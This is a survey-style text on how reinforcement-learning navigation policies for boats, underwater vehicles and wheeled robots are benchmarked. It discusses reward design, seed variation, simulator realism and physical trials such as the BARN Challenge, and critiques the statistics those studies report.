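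With few runs, the dangerous condition may not appear. In 20 runs drawn from this mix, there is a 36% chance that none has a strong current. Testers can avoid this by fixing the number of runs per condition in advance and reporting the rate for each condition separately, but they still test only the conditions they thought of. To cover other conditions, some researchers search the network's inputs directly and estimate a violation rate, the share of inputs in a chosen range on which the network breaks a safety rule.

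### Variation between training runs

Training also involves chance. The network starts with random weights and tries random commands, and a number called the *seed* determines both. The same algorithm with a different seed produces a different network, sometimes a much worse one.

Suppose five training runs produce four networks that never collide and one that collides in 10% of episodes. With 1,000 test episodes per network, the pooled collision rate is 2%, with a 95% interval of about ±0.4 percentage points if all 5,000 episodes are treated as alike. None of the five networks has a collision rate near 2%, and more test episodes would narrow the interval without helping to predict how often the next network trained will collide. Researchers therefore need to report the spread between networks separately from the uncertainty about each network's own rate.

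Tomilin and colleagues measured how much scores vary between random seeds by training every method 20 times on each Level 1 task. With two seeds, the half-width of the 95% interval was about 90% of the mean score. It fell to 40% with three seeds and 22% with five, and more slowly after that. A small sample can also understate the variation. On two of the eight tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three networks happened to perform alike.

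Many navigation studies train each method with too few random seeds to show how it would perform if retrained. Li and colleagues used ten seeds for their Safety-Gymnasium tasks but only one for their simulated cars, because training took so long. Their 2,000 test runs per scenario therefore describe only one trained network per method. This is enough for someone who plans to deploy that same network without further training, but it is weak evidence that COX-Q would produce a safer car than its competitors if they were all trained again.

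## Simulated water with waves and currents

On water, the same command can move a boat differently from one moment to the next, so a benchmark needs to model the water as well as the boat. Two early benchmarks by overlapping teams attempted this, one from 2021 with waves and one from 2024 with currents. Newer studies have superseded both by using recorded weather and ship traffic, and a few have run trained policies on real boats.

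### A boat on waves

Marchesini and colleagues built their benchmark in Unity, a video game engine. The water surface is a sheet of triangles, and the simulator moves their corners to form waves. Smaller triangles make finer waves but take more computing time. The team decided against simulating the water as particles because they considered particles unsuitable for large surfaces. Unity also calculates gravity, friction, viscosity and collisions.

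The simulated boat copies a drone from INTCATCH, an EU project on water quality. Its top speed is 3 m/s and it receives ten commands a second, so it travels up to 30 cm between commands. It has the same sensors, network and reward as the boat in the first section. Targets appear at random places free of obstacles.

Spread evenly over a half-circle, the boat's only 15 lidar beams are about 13 degrees apart, which leaves a gap of 1.1 m between neighbouring beams at a distance of 5 m. A mooring post could stand in that gap undetected. *ASVSim (AirSim for Surface Vehicles)* (2025), a newer simulator, has a lidar with 3,600 readings and gives the policy the shortest one in each 10-degree sector. This keeps the input small (36 numbers) but makes a thin post much less likely to be missed.

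### Mutate, test, average

Rainbow and PPO both improve a single network step by step, and they can get stuck with a mediocre one. Marchesini and colleagues therefore interrupt the training from time to time and try out random variants:

1. The algorithm makes five copies of the current network and adds random noise to about a fifth of the weights in each.
2. The five copies and the unchanged original drive to a set of targets that the researchers chose by hand. Each network has its own copy of the simulator, and its score is the number of targets it reaches.
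3. If the original has the best score, ordinary training continues with the original.
4. If one of the copies wins, the original moves part of the way towards it:

$$\theta \leftarrow \tau\,\theta + (1-\tau)\,\theta_{\text{best}}, \qquad \tau = 0.6.$$

Here $\theta$ is the original's weights and $\theta_{\text{best}}$ is the winning copy's. A weight that is 0.50 in the original and 0.70 in the copy becomes 0.58. Ordinary training then resumes from the new weights. With Rainbow, which can learn from the experiences of other policies, the algorithm also saves some of the copies' experiences for later training.

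The averaging limits the damage if a copy won by luck. But nobody has tested the averaged network, and a mixture of two good networks may not be good. Like the reward, the score doesn't include clearance.

Marchesini and colleagues trained each method with ten seeds for up to 2,000 epochs (rounds of training). For each seed, all methods started from the same weights and met the same sequence of targets, so none had an easier course. The approximate success rates were:

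| Base algorithm | Alone | With mutated copies, no averaging | With mutated copies and averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow | 70% | 90% | 95% |
| PPO | 60% | 80% | 95% |

The middle column shows an earlier method by two of the same researchers. It accounts for 20 of the 25 percentage points gained over Rainbow and 20 of the 35 gained over PPO, so the averaging contributed less than the total gains suggest. Every method was also given the same number of epochs, but repeatedly testing six networks requires additional simulated driving. Marchesini and colleagues don't report how much, and some of the gain over plain Rainbow may come from this extra experience.

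The remaining 5% of attempts may be crashes or other failures. The team also searched the trained networks for inputs that lead to dangerous commands and found such inputs in networks with high success rates.

### How much difficulty do the waves add?

Marchesini and colleagues argue that the unpredictable water makes the task much harder. They may be right, but they report no run on flat water, so PPO's 60% could be due to the waves, the obstacles, the size of the network or the limit of 2,000 epochs. They also don't give the wave height, so nobody can compare the simulated surface with a particular lake.

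A control experiment would train one policy on flat water and another on waves, then test both policies on each surface. If the first succeeded in 95% of attempts on flat water and 70% on waves, while the second succeeded in 95% on both, the waves would be a danger that training can overcome. If both policies succeeded in 60% of attempts on either surface, the waves would hardly matter and something else would be causing most of the failures. Raising the waves in steps would also show where a policy starts to fail, which is more useful than a comparison of two surfaces to someone deciding whether to launch a boat on a windy day.

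The team tried several network designs before choosing one with a memory layer, but they published no success rate for a network without memory. The 2021 results therefore don't show whether memory helps in waves.

### Caves with currents

By 2024, simulating water as particles had become much more practical. Corsi and colleagues used ZibraAI Liquids, a Unity add-on with adjustable viscosity and surface tension. In early tests, the add-on simulated 300,000 particles in 7 milliseconds on a modest graphics card.

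The benchmark has two kinds of course. On the surface, a boat has to reach a target among rocks and reefs, and the simulator generates a new map for every episode. Underwater, a vehicle has to find its way through a cave. The vehicle receives 31 numbers: readings from 28 distance sensors covering the half-circle ahead, the direction of the target, and its own speeds. It can move forward, turn, and change its depth.

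The underwater policy learns with PPO in three stages of increasing difficulty, a method called *curriculum learning*:

| Stage | Cave | Current |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | wide | none |
| 2 | narrow passages between wider areas | half strength |
| 3 | long series of bends | full strength |

Training moves to the next stage after 1.5 and 2.5 million time steps, and each new stage starts with the weights from the previous one. To protect what the policy has learned, Corsi and colleagues also reduced PPO's clipping range from 0.2 to 0.1 during the curriculum and lowered the learning rate for the last stage.

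The team compared this with a policy trained on the whole task from the beginning, for the same total number of steps. Across ten seeds, the curriculum was slightly faster and ended with about the same reward. The team reports that it also led to fewer collisions, but shows those results only in a chart, without printed values.

Even a precise figure would be hard to attribute to the gradual increase in current, because the shape of the cave and the learning rate change along with it. One could separate these effects by training on the same three caves, in the same order, with the current at full strength throughout. The team doesn't give the current's speed in metres per second, so even the full-strength current can't be compared with the vehicle's speed.

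The replay test from the first section, which resulted in three wall contacts, is the only direct comparison in either benchmark of the same task with and without moving water. It uses one path and a vehicle that cannot correct its course, so it doesn't measure how much harder the current makes the task for a trained policy.

### The price of a collision

Corsi and colleagues first gave rewards only for certain events, with 10 for reaching the goal, −10 for a collision and −1 for running out of time. The vehicle never learned to reach the goal. They then added a reward for progress at every step. The straight line to the exit of a winding cave runs through rock, so they placed invisible panels along the tunnel and measured the remaining distance from panel to panel.

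This standard reward is the one from the first section, with 500 for the goal and a deduction of 0.01 for each time step and each collision. Progress adds up to 0.03 per step. A vehicle that scrapes along a wall at full speed therefore earns

$$0.03 - 0.01 - 0.01 = 0.01$$

per step, while one that waits in open water loses 0.01. It would take 50,000 collisions to cancel the reward for reaching the goal.

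Discounting makes the collision penalty even less important. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a goal 500 steps away is worth about 3.3 now, and arriving one step later reduces this by 0.033. Saving a single step is worth three collisions, and more as the goal gets closer. The policy therefore gets a higher return by cutting a corner and bumping into the rock if this saves time.

All this assumes that a collision doesn't end the training episode. If it did, the real penalty would be losing the chance to earn the 500 for reaching the goal. Corsi and colleagues don't state the rule, but they count collisions and mention a special rule for their final test, under which one contact is a failure. Both suggest that the vehicle normally continues after a collision. The constants are also uncertain. The published training curves level off at a reward of about 1,200. With 500 for the goal and at most 0.02 per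 step after the time penalty, an episode would have to last at least 35,000 steps to reach that total, so the curves may use different constants or add up rewards in another way.

Other marine studies penalise collisions far more heavily. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Perturbation-mitigated USV Navigation with Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated surface vehicle to avoid obstacles in unknown currents, with a collision penalty of 50. The last column of the table shows how far a vehicle must move towards the goal to offset the penalty for one collision, assuming that all three simulators measure distance in metres.

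| Study | Goal | Collision | Each time step | Progress that offsets a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marchesini and colleagues | +1 | −1 | 0 | 1 m |
| Corsi and colleagues, standard reward | +500 | −0.01 | −0.01 | 1 mm |
| Zhang and colleagues | +100 | −50 | −1 | 50 m |

If a robot trained with the second reward often touches the walls, the current may be pushing it into them, or the penalty for contact may be too small for the policy to learn to avoid them. Training with the same reward in still water would help distinguish these explanations. Corsi and colleagues don't describe such a test, so their benchmark doesn't show that currents cause PPO to fail.

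When they later added the penalty for being close to walls, they left the collision penalty at 0.01. Each of the 28 sensors adds more to the new penalty the closer its obstacle is, up to a total of 0.6 per step. If all sensors have the same weight, one that reads zero adds about 0.02. A wall right against the robot that fills a quarter of its field of view then adds 0.15 per step, 15 times the collision penalty.

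In the most difficult test cave, this change reduced collisions and increased the average distance from the walls, but some unsafe behaviour remained. Corsi and colleagues again give the results only as charts, so the size of the improvement can't be stated. Because the water was the same, the improvement suggests that the standard reward had caused some of the collisions.

### Porth yr Ogof

For their final test, Corsi and colleagues used a model of part of Porth yr Ogof, a cave in South Wales that often floods. The model comes from a 3D scan of the cave. The policy had not trained in this environment and had no map. It started from random positions and had to reach the end of the cave. Any contact with the rock counted as a failure.

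This rule is much stricter than the reward used in training. A policy that occasionally collides can do well in training and still fail here, so the cave is a good test of whether the distance penalty and the curriculum were enough. The team reports the success rate only in a chart and doesn't give the number of runs. They conclude that the vehicle can explore the whole cave without "catastrophic collisions", a term they don't define, but that it still has safety problems in some situations. For the surface course, they also give figures only in a chart, and they report that PPO struggles to find a good policy, especially in terms of safety.

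The rock walls in this test are realistic, but the water is the simulated fluid from training. Nobody measured the currents in the real cave for comparison. The test therefore shows whether the policy can handle a new cave shape, but gives little evidence of how it would perform in a real flood.

### Recorded weather and traffic

Newer simulators take some of their conditions from recorded data. *Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning for Data-Driven Maritime Navigation* (2025) introduced MariNav, in which a ship learns to choose routes through the Gulf of St. Lawrence. Each training episode uses the recorded wind from a random day in August 2024. This gives a realistic mix of summer weather but includes no winter storms. According to a comparison of simulators in *JaxNaviSim* (Pham, Brahmanage and colleagues, 2026), MariNav also doesn't check for collisions, so it can't measure safety in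 the sense used here.

JaxNaviSim recreates traffic in eight areas of the Singapore Strait from about 141 million position reports that ships sent in 2024. A policy takes over one of the recorded ships, steers it every 10 seconds, and has to reach the place where the real ship anchored or left the area. An episode counts as a collision if the outlines of two hulls overlap. The policies train on traffic from January to September and are tested on traffic from October to December.

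The learned policies reached most destinations but collided in 20% to 45% of episodes. Adding a safety layer, which predicts the short-term movements of nearby ships and changes the policy's commands when necessary, reduced the collision rate to between 1% and 3%. A frozen policy can evidently be much safer with such a layer than without it, and a benchmark that tests only the network would miss this improvement.

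Two features of the simulator affect these rates in opposite directions. The other ships normally follow their recorded tracks and don't get out of the way, so some of the collisions might not happen in real traffic. But the standard motion model lets the policy choose the ship's change of position and heading directly, within loose limits and without inertia. A simulated tanker can therefore stop or turn more sharply than a real one, and avoid collisions that a real tanker could not.

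JaxNaviSim can also add sea-surface currents and pass the local current to the policy as an input, so the policy doesn't have to infer it from the ship's drift. The 20% to 45% range alone isn't enough to determine how much of the risk is due to currents.

Zhang and colleagues concentrate on a different kind of change. Their vehicle moves through unknown currents, but what they vary on purpose is the noise in its sensors, which depends on conditions such as weather and sea state. Ordinary training minimises the average error over all kinds of noise, so a policy can do badly under one of them as long as it does well under the rest. Their method sorts the stored experiences into $J$ groups by type of noise and minimises the largest of the group errors:

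$$\min_\theta \max_{1 \le j \le J} L_j(\theta),$$

where $L_j(\theta)$ is the average training error in group $j$. In simulation, they report a success rate 13.51% higher and a collision rate 12.28% lower than those of the next best method. This is evidence about noisy sensors on moving water, and not about stronger or weaker currents.

Currents do change from episode to episode in the simulator of Cui, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Sim2Sea*, who trained a policy for a 17-ton vessel with PPO. At the start of each episode, the simulator draws a main direction $\mathbf{d}_{\text{main}}$ and a peak speed $A$. The current at time $t$ is then

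$$\mathbf{v}_{\text{current}} = A\, f(t)\, \mathbf{d}_{\text{main}} + \epsilon\, \mathbf{d}_{\text{random}}(t),$$

where $f(t)$ varies between 0.8 and 1.0 and the second term is a small random disturbance. The vessel thus meets a different current in each episode, and that current stays fairly steady until the episode ends. The policy gets a history of recent observations from which it can work out how the water is moving. A tide that turns halfway through a trip does not occur in this model.

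Before each decision, a geometric check also removes headings that would soon lead to a collision. It covers a short period, for example the next five control steps. On the two simulated courses, a coastline and a harbour entrance, success rates were as follows:

| Method | Coastline | Harbour |
|---|---|---|
| Sim2Sea | 93% | 90% |
| Learned policy rewarded for following collision rules at sea | 83% | 77% |
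| Learned policy rewarded for avoiding collision courses | 77% | 47% |
| Geometric method without learning | 70% | 67% |

Cui and colleagues trained three networks for each learned method and tested them in ten runs per course. If that means ten runs per network, 93% is 28 successes out of 30 and 83% is 25, a small difference. The gap to the 47% in the harbour is larger and less likely to be chance. But Sim2Sea differs from the other learned methods in several ways, and all of them faced the same kind of water, so the table doesn't show what the changing currents contributed.

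### Trials on real boats

A few studies have tested simulation-trained policies on real water, but none of those described here tested a boat among physical rocks in a measured current. *Evaluating Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surface Vehicle Control* (Batista, Aravecchia and colleagues, 2025) used a 36 kg catamaran, 1.35 m long, that collects floating waste. A trial succeeded when the boat passed within 30 cm of a given point. There were no obstacles, so the trials provide no collision rate, but they show how a frozen policy performs when the boat and its surroundings change.

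During training, the boat's drag, centre of mass and thrust varied, and random forces of up to 2.5 newtons pushed it. The baseline was *model predictive control* (MPC), which uses a mathematical model of the boat to plan its movements over the next three seconds and recalculates the plan 20 times a second.

The boat had no wind sensor, and the local forecast was often wrong for the test site, so the team let the boat drift for eight minutes with its motors off and recorded its motion. It drifted forwards at up to 0.34 m/s, about a fifth of its top speed of 1.6 m/s. Drifting is a cheap way to measure disturbances, and other trials could easily copy it. However, it only measures conditions before the test, and the wind may change during the test.

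For the disturbed runs, Batista and colleagues attached a 4 kg weight 38 cm to the right of the centre and towed a net of partly filled bottles, also off-centre. The average results were:

| Measure | Learned policy: normal / disturbed | MPC: normal / disturbed |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds per metre of distance to the goal | 1.09 / 1.25 | 1.18 / 1.35 |
| Extra path length | 0.25 m / 0.16 m | 0.70 m / 0.78 m |
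| Change in motor effort | +27% | +9% |

The learned policy and MPC slowed down by about the same amount, 14% and 15%. The learned policy kept a straighter course but needed a larger increase in power to do so. For a boat passing between rocks, the straighter course would probably matter more, though nobody tested this.

The difference was much larger in simulation. When the centre of mass shifted by up to 12.5 cm, the learned policy still reached nearly all of its goals, while the success rate of MPC fell sharply. The weight in the field trial was too small to reproduce this. Four kilograms at a distance of 38 cm move the centre of mass of a 36 kg boat by only about 4 cm, well within the 10 cm covered in training. The field trial thus confirms that the policy can handle moderate changes of a familiar kind, but does not confirm the more extreme simulated results.

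The most serious problem was in the motor controls. When the target was close but well off to one side, the boat turned too far and had trouble reaching it much more often than in simulation. Batista and colleagues connected an oscilloscope to the control electronics and found that changing from full reverse to full forward took about two seconds, a delay missing from the simulator. At top speed, a boat covers up to 3.2 m in that time, so the same error could easily cause a collision among obstacles. Training had varied many properties of the boat, but not this delay, because nobody knew about it. The propeller blades also broke during the project, and the team had to measure the thrust again after replacing them.

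In the follow-up study, *Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception*, Batista, Aravecchia and Pradalier (2026) compared simulation and reality more systematically. They trained the policy in one simulator and checked it in a second with independent physics, which can reveal whether the policy relies on peculiarities of the first. They then ran matching tests in the second simulator and on the real boat under 14 kinds of disturbance. In these tests, a software module imitated the camera's output identically in both settings, so that differences in the results would come from the boat's motion and not from errors in recognising a bottle.

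The policy reached its targets to within centimetres and coped well with the disturbances tested. Poorer performance was again mainly due to the simulator's inaccurate model of the motors. Matching tests like these are a good way to find out which simulated results to trust. The boat carried a lidar, but the team did not use it in these experiments, so obstacle avoidance was still untested.

Cui and colleagues came closer to that. They installed their policy on the real 17-ton vessel without further training and ran it through the two courses at 10 knots (about 5 m/s). The coastlines and fixed obstacles were virtual shapes laid over open water, while the system received the positions of real ships nearby from their radio reports. A human operator stayed on board to take over if necessary. Hitting a virtual obstacle does no damage, and the test still includes real water and the vessel's own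 inertia. However, it doesn't show whether the sensors would detect a real rock.

The complete policy reached its goals without a collision. A version trained without randomised conditions steered in rapid zigzags, and a version without a history of observations moved erratically and collided. This agrees with the argument that a policy needs both varied training and memory to handle hidden currents. But the version that zigzagged also trained without small errors in its sensors and commands, so the zigzags may not be due to the missing currents. The trials show that the policy can work on a real vessel. But Cui and colleagues don't report the number of trials or the wind, waves and current on the day, so readers can't work out a collision rate or the weather in which the policy would stop being safe.

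## Obstacle courses for wheeled robots, simulated and physical

Testing a robot among real obstacles is easier on land than on water, because hitting a cardboard box does little damage. Roboticists have run such tests every year since 2022 in the BARN (Benchmark Autonomous Robot Navigation) Challenge, a competition at the robotics conference ICRA. Each team writes navigation software for the same wheeled robot, which has to cross a dense field of obstacles without touching any. *Autonomous Ground Navigation in Highly Constrained Spaces*, by the organisers Xiao, Xu and colleagues, describes the latest edition, held in Vienna in June 2026. Their reports on earlier editions have the same main title.

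The winning team's robot succeeded in at least 498 of 500 simulated runs, but in only 7 of 18 physical ones. None of the four finalists used machine learning.

The obstacles stay where they are during a run, and nobody changes the floor or the robot. The competition therefore tests whether a robot can cope with an unfamiliar layout, but not with non-stationary conditions.

### How the courses are made and scored

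The robot is a Clearpath Jackal, which steers by turning its left and right wheels at different speeds. It has a lidar that covers 270 degrees and a top speed of 2 m/s. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Autonomous Navigation*, used the competition's 300 public courses, up to 250 of them to train policies and the other 50 to test them. On their project page, Xu and colleagues explain how a program generates each course:

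1. It takes a grid of 30 by 30 cells, which covers an area 4.5 m square, and fills 15% to 30% of the cells at random.
2. It goes over the grid two to four times. Each time, it fills every empty cell that has more than five filled neighbours and clears every filled cell that has none.
3. It discards the grid if there is no way through.

The second step turns scattered blocks into clumps that look more like real obstacles. Some courses are nearly open, while others barely leave room for the robot.

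For the qualifying round, the organisers run each team's software ten times on each of 50 secret courses. The score for a run on course $i$ is

$$s_i = \mathbb{1}_i^{\text{success}} \times \frac{OT_i}{\mathrm{clip}(AT_i,\ 2\,OT_i,\ 8\,OT_i)}.$$

The first factor is 1 if the robot reaches the goal without a collision and 0 otherwise. $AT_i$ is the time the robot took, and $OT_i$ is the time it would need to drive the shortest path at top speed. The clip function raises any time below $2\,OT_i$ to $2\,OT_i$ and lowers any time above $8\,OT_i$ to $8\,OT_i$. On a 10 m path, $OT_i$ is 5 seconds. A robot that arrives within 10 seconds scores 0.5, one that takes 20 seconds scores 0.25, and one that takes 40 seconds or more scores 0.125.

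Robots with very different crash rates can earn the same middling average. A robot that crashes in 40% of its runs and finishes the rest within 10 seconds averages 0.30, as does one that never crashes but takes about 17 seconds. An average near the maximum is possible only if almost every run succeeds. The 2026 winner, a team called IN2BOT from the Beijing Institute of Technology, averaged 0.4975. Since a success earns at most 0.5, the team must have succeeded in at least 498 of 500 runs.

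### From simulation to cardboard boxes

The organisers invited seven of the 17 teams to Vienna, and four competed. A fifth team came but withdrew because it could not get its software to work on the physical robot. The organisers built three courses out of 200 cardboard boxes, each with an obvious passage that left only a few centimetres of clearance around the robot.

On each course, a team had five minutes to set up and then one "cold" run without adjustment to the course. It then had 20 to 25 minutes for five timed runs and could adjust its software between them. Only the three best runs per course counted, so the highest possible result was 9.

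| Team | Simulated score | Official physical result | All physical runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| IN2BOT | 0.4975 | 7/9 | 7/18 |
| EW-Glab | 0.4880 | 5/9 | 7/18 |
| UFAM + INDT | 0.4814 | 0/9 | 0/18 |
| Team Robo | 0.4515 | 3/9 | 3/18 |

The official results make the robots look more reliable than they were. Suppose a robot succeeds in exactly half of its runs. If $X$ is its number of successes in five timed runs, the average number that count is

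$$\mathbb{E}[\min(X, 3)] = \frac{5 \cdot 1 + 10 \cdot 2 + 16 \cdot 3}{32} \approx 2.3$$

per course, or about 6.8 out of 9 over three courses. An official result of 7/9 is therefore what one would expect from a robot that fails every other time.

The fall from 498 out of 500 to 7 out of 18 is not all due to the simulator, because the organisers made the Vienna courses longer and tighter than those of earlier years. Some failures were also unrelated to navigation. A nearby robot race disrupted the wireless connection, and on the third course EW-Glab could not connect to its robot for most of its session. IN2BOT had no interruptions on that course and gained three successes there, which decided the competition.

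IN2BOT's software first plans a route with A*, a standard method for finding short paths. It then sorts the lidar readings by direction, looks for open gaps, and picks a heading that suits both the route and the gaps. Hand-written rules slow the robot down before sharp turns, and a final check stops it from driving forward if something is too close. The robot took about five times as long as a person steering it by remote control.

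Even so, it needed adjustments on every course. Of the 12 cold runs by the four teams, only one succeeded.

### Learned and classical planners

A *classical* planner follows rules that engineers wrote, with adjustable parameters such as the distance to keep from obstacles. The table below compares each year's best simulated entry with the physical winner.

| Year | Best entry in simulation | Its physical result | Physical winner |
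|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | reinforcement learning, 0.2415 of 0.25 | 2/9 | classical, 8/9 |
| 2023 | classical, 0.2490 of 0.25 | 9/9 | same team |
| 2024 | imitation learning, 0.4762 of 0.5 | 6/9 | same team |
| 2025 | individual entrant, 0.4878 of 0.5 | did not compete | classical, 7/9 |
| 2026 | classical, 0.4975 of 0.5 | 7/9 | same team |

The physical results of different years are not directly comparable, since the organisers build new courses each time and often change the rules.

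The largest drop for a learned policy came in 2022. A Temple University team had trained the policy with PPO in a simulated lobby with 34 moving pedestrians, using a simulated Turtlebot2, which is smaller than the Jackal. Xiao and colleagues (2022) report that most of the policy's physical collisions were light grazes on the side, which a smaller robot might have avoided. The Temple team also pointed out that the simulated courses included open spaces, while all the physical ones were tight.

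The organisers had planned to run every finalist's software as submitted, but no team, including those using classical planners, completed a run without a collision. They then gave each team 30 minutes per course to adjust its system, followed by 30 minutes for the timed runs. The winners, from the University of Texas at Austin, changed the parameters of their classical planner until the robot got through. The Temple team could not retrain a network in that time, so it added a hand-written rule that turned the robot towards open space when an obstacle came too close. This helped in some places but not in others. The results of 8/9 and 2/9 therefore partly reflect how easily each team could fix its system on the spot.

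A learned planner with better recovery rules did well the next year. The company Inventec used a network for normal driving and a separate program to predict the robot's next 20 steps. If the predicted path touched an obstacle, the robot backed up. According to Xiao and colleagues (2023), the robot succeeded in all six counted runs on the first two courses and in none on the third. Temple's entry succeeded in none of its nine runs that year, but the team could not travel to London, so the organisers ran its software without any adjustments. Classical planners had failed under the same conditions the year before.

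In 2024, a learned planner from the Korean university KAIST won both rounds. The team trained a network to imitate the classical planner that had won in 2023. They added random noise to the commands during the demonstrations so that the network would also learn from imperfect situations. The physical robot completed all ten timed runs on the first two courses, faster than any other finalist, but failed all five on the third. A classical planner from the Hong Kong Polytechnic University succeeded in three of its five runs there.

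Xiao and colleagues (2024) take KAIST's win as a sign that the gap between simulation and reality was small. However, the KAIST team added a safety layer for the physical runs only, so the simulated and physical results come from different systems. The layer checked the area the robot was about to drive through and made the robot slow down, turn or back up if something was in the way.

KAIST switched to reinforcement learning in 2025, hoping it would work better on the physical robot. Its simulated score was 0.4611, slightly lower than before, and illness kept the team from competing in the physical finals. Temple's two entries therefore remain the main physical evidence on reinforcement learning from the competition. One used a policy made for a different robot, and the other was not adjusted for the courses.

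The 2025 finals also show how poorly a simulated score can predict a physical result. Xiao and colleagues report that the physical winner, RRSL from Michigan Technological University, scored 0.3558 in simulation. The runner-up, RobotiXX, scored 0.4873 in simulation but only 3/9 on the physical courses. The rules were more lenient that year because touching a box counted as a collision only if the box moved. RRSL's robot grazed boxes several times, whereas RobotiXX's successful runs involved no contact.

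### Why the physical robots failed

According to the reports, several differences between the simulator and the physical robot are to blame, including delay. In 2022, the Texas team completed three careful runs on a course and then tried to drive faster, but most of the fast runs ended in a collision. Xiao and colleagues think the delay between sensing and moving contributed. In a tenth of a second, a robot covers 5 cm at 0.5 m/s but 20 cm at 2 m/s, far more than the few centimetres of clearance.

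Fast turns also cause errors in the robot's estimate of its own position. The robot then places obstacles in the wrong spot on its map, and a route that was safe may no longer be. Wheel slip can cause such errors, but the 2022 report doesn't trace the errors it describes to slip.

Sensor noise may explain some of EW-Glab's failures in 2025. The team's planner used only some of the available sample points, which, combined with the noise, made narrow gaps hard to detect. Other failures were probably software bugs. For example, the Hong Kong team's software may have been written for a different number of sensor readings than it received.

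These explanations are the judgement of the organisers and teams after the event, and nobody repeated a failed run with the delay or the noise removed. Matching tests, like those Batista and colleagues ran with their catamaran, would be a better way to find the cause.

In 2022, many robots failed by getting stuck. They detected an obstacle, turned, backed up, drove forward and detected the same obstacle again. The published results count both getting stuck and crashing as failures, so they don't provide a physical collision rate.

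### Which training techniques help

Competing teams differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell why one did better. Xu and colleagues instead tested individual techniques on the same robot with the same learning algorithm, TD3, which estimates returns like a deep Q-network but can output any speed within a range. The policy received 720 lidar distances and the position of the goal, and issued five commands a second. A run failed if the robot hit something or took longer than 80 seconds.

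They set out four requirements for a learned navigation system: it should cope with incomplete sensor information, be safe, learn from limited data, and work in new places. Unless otherwise noted in the table, the policies were trained on 50 courses with fixed obstacles and tested on 50 new ones. The success rates are averages over three training runs.

| Requirement | Technique | Success without it | Success with it |
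|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete information | memory of the last four steps, fixed obstacles | 65% | 68% |
| Incomplete information | memory of the last four steps, moving walls | 67% | 82% |
| Safety | separate cost for collisions | 65% | 74% |
| Safety | planning with a learned model | 65% | 70% |
| Limited data | learned model, after 500,000 steps | 58% | 48% |
| New places | 250 training courses instead of 50 | 65% | 74% |

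Both memory results come from the best network design in each case. With fixed obstacles, the best design did worse when its memory grew from four steps to eight, falling from 68% to 46%. This may be because most of the extra readings were irrelevant and made learning harder.

Unexpectedly, the separate collision cost helped only on new courses. On the training courses, policies with and without it both succeeded about 80% of the time. Although the cost was meant for safety, it mainly helped with the fourth requirement. Xu and colleagues suspect that it keeps the policy from relying too much on details of the training courses.

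A learned model predicts what the robot will sense after a command, so the robot can compare the predicted results of different commands before choosing one. After 500,000 steps, the best policy with a model was 10 percentage points behind the policy without one, although researchers often expect a model to reduce the amount of driving needed for training. The policy with a model moved ahead only after two million steps.

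Training on more courses had the clearest effect. Success on new courses rose from 43% with five training courses to 74% with 250. A gap in success rate of about five percentage points remained between training courses and new ones.

### Slow failures

Xu and colleagues report *survival time*, the average length of a failed run, rather than how many of the failures were collisions. They reason that a robot that can't reach the goal should at least avoid crashing for as long as possible. They also compare the policies with the dynamic window approach (DWA), a classical planner that simulates many possible speeds for a short time ahead and picks the best.

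| System | Success | Survival time in failed runs | Time in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy | 65% | 8.0 s | 7.5 s |
| Separate collision cost | 74% | 16.2 s | 8.6 s |
| Planning with a learned model | 70% | 55.7 s | 24.7 s |
| DWA | 82% | 62.7 s | 35.6 s |

Xu and colleagues also give DWA's survival time as 88.6 seconds in their text. Runs last at most 80 seconds, so the average can't be that high, and the figure of 62.7 seconds is more plausible.

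A long survival time is weak evidence of safety. A slow robot takes longer to hit a wall, and each run that times out counts as 80 seconds in the average. If the policy with a learned model crashed after 25 seconds on average, about 56% of its failures would have to be timeouts, and it would collide in roughly 13% of all runs. If it crashed later on average, more of its failures would be collisions. A count of collisions and timeouts would have shown the actual split.

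DWA had the highest success rate but took almost five times as long as the ordinary policy. Whether the higher success rate is worth the extra time depends on the job. A robot that delivers meals in a hospital can probably be slow. The comparison doesn't show how safe the learned policies would be if they also drove slowly.

### Nine physical runs per policy

Xu and colleagues then put one trained policy of each kind on a physical Jackal. The robot drove three times through each of three fixed-obstacle courses, one of them 30 m long.

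| System | Success in simulation | Physical successes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy, 50 courses | 65% | 2/9 |
| Memory of four steps | 68% | 7/9 |
| Separate collision cost | 74% | 6/9 |
| Planning with a learned model | 70% | 6/9 |
| Ordinary policy, 250 courses | 74% | 9/9 |
| DWA | 82% | 8/9 |

Nine runs are enough to detect a large difference. If the policies trained on 50 and 250 courses were equally reliable and all runs were independent, a gap this large in favour of the second would occur in only about one in 900 comparisons. The differences between 6, 7 and 8 successes are too small to distinguish from chance. Even 9 successes out of 9 are compatible with a failure rate of up to 28%, by the calculation used earlier for the boat.

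The runs were not really independent either. The policy with a learned model succeeded in all six runs on the two shorter courses and failed all three on the long one. KAIST's robot showed the same pattern in 2024. One run on each of nine courses would have been more informative than three runs on each of three. The results also depend on chance in training, since only one network of each kind drove the physical robot.

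Memory improved the success rate by only three percentage points in simulation, but the physical robot went from two successes to seven. Xu and colleagues suggest that past readings are more useful in the real world because it is less predictable than the simulator. This fits the argument that memory helps a policy detect hidden causes. But the ordinary policy in the physical test may also have been worse than usual by chance.

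The policy trained on 250 courses was also much faster than DWA. It took 4.6, 6.6 and 22.6 seconds on the three courses, while DWA took 16.2, 35.2 and 66.9 seconds. At the BARN Challenge in the same year, by contrast, the policy trained with reinforcement learning came last. Training may explain the difference, since Xu and colleagues trained their policy on the robot it later drove and on courses like those in the competition. Their physical courses may also have been easier.

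### Obstacles that move

Xu and colleagues also built two kinds of simulated course with moving obstacles. In one, 10 to 15 boxes move in random directions across a 13.5 m by 13.5 m field at 1 to 1.5 m/s. In the other, two long parallel walls move in opposite directions across the robot's path, and the robot can get through only while they are moving apart.

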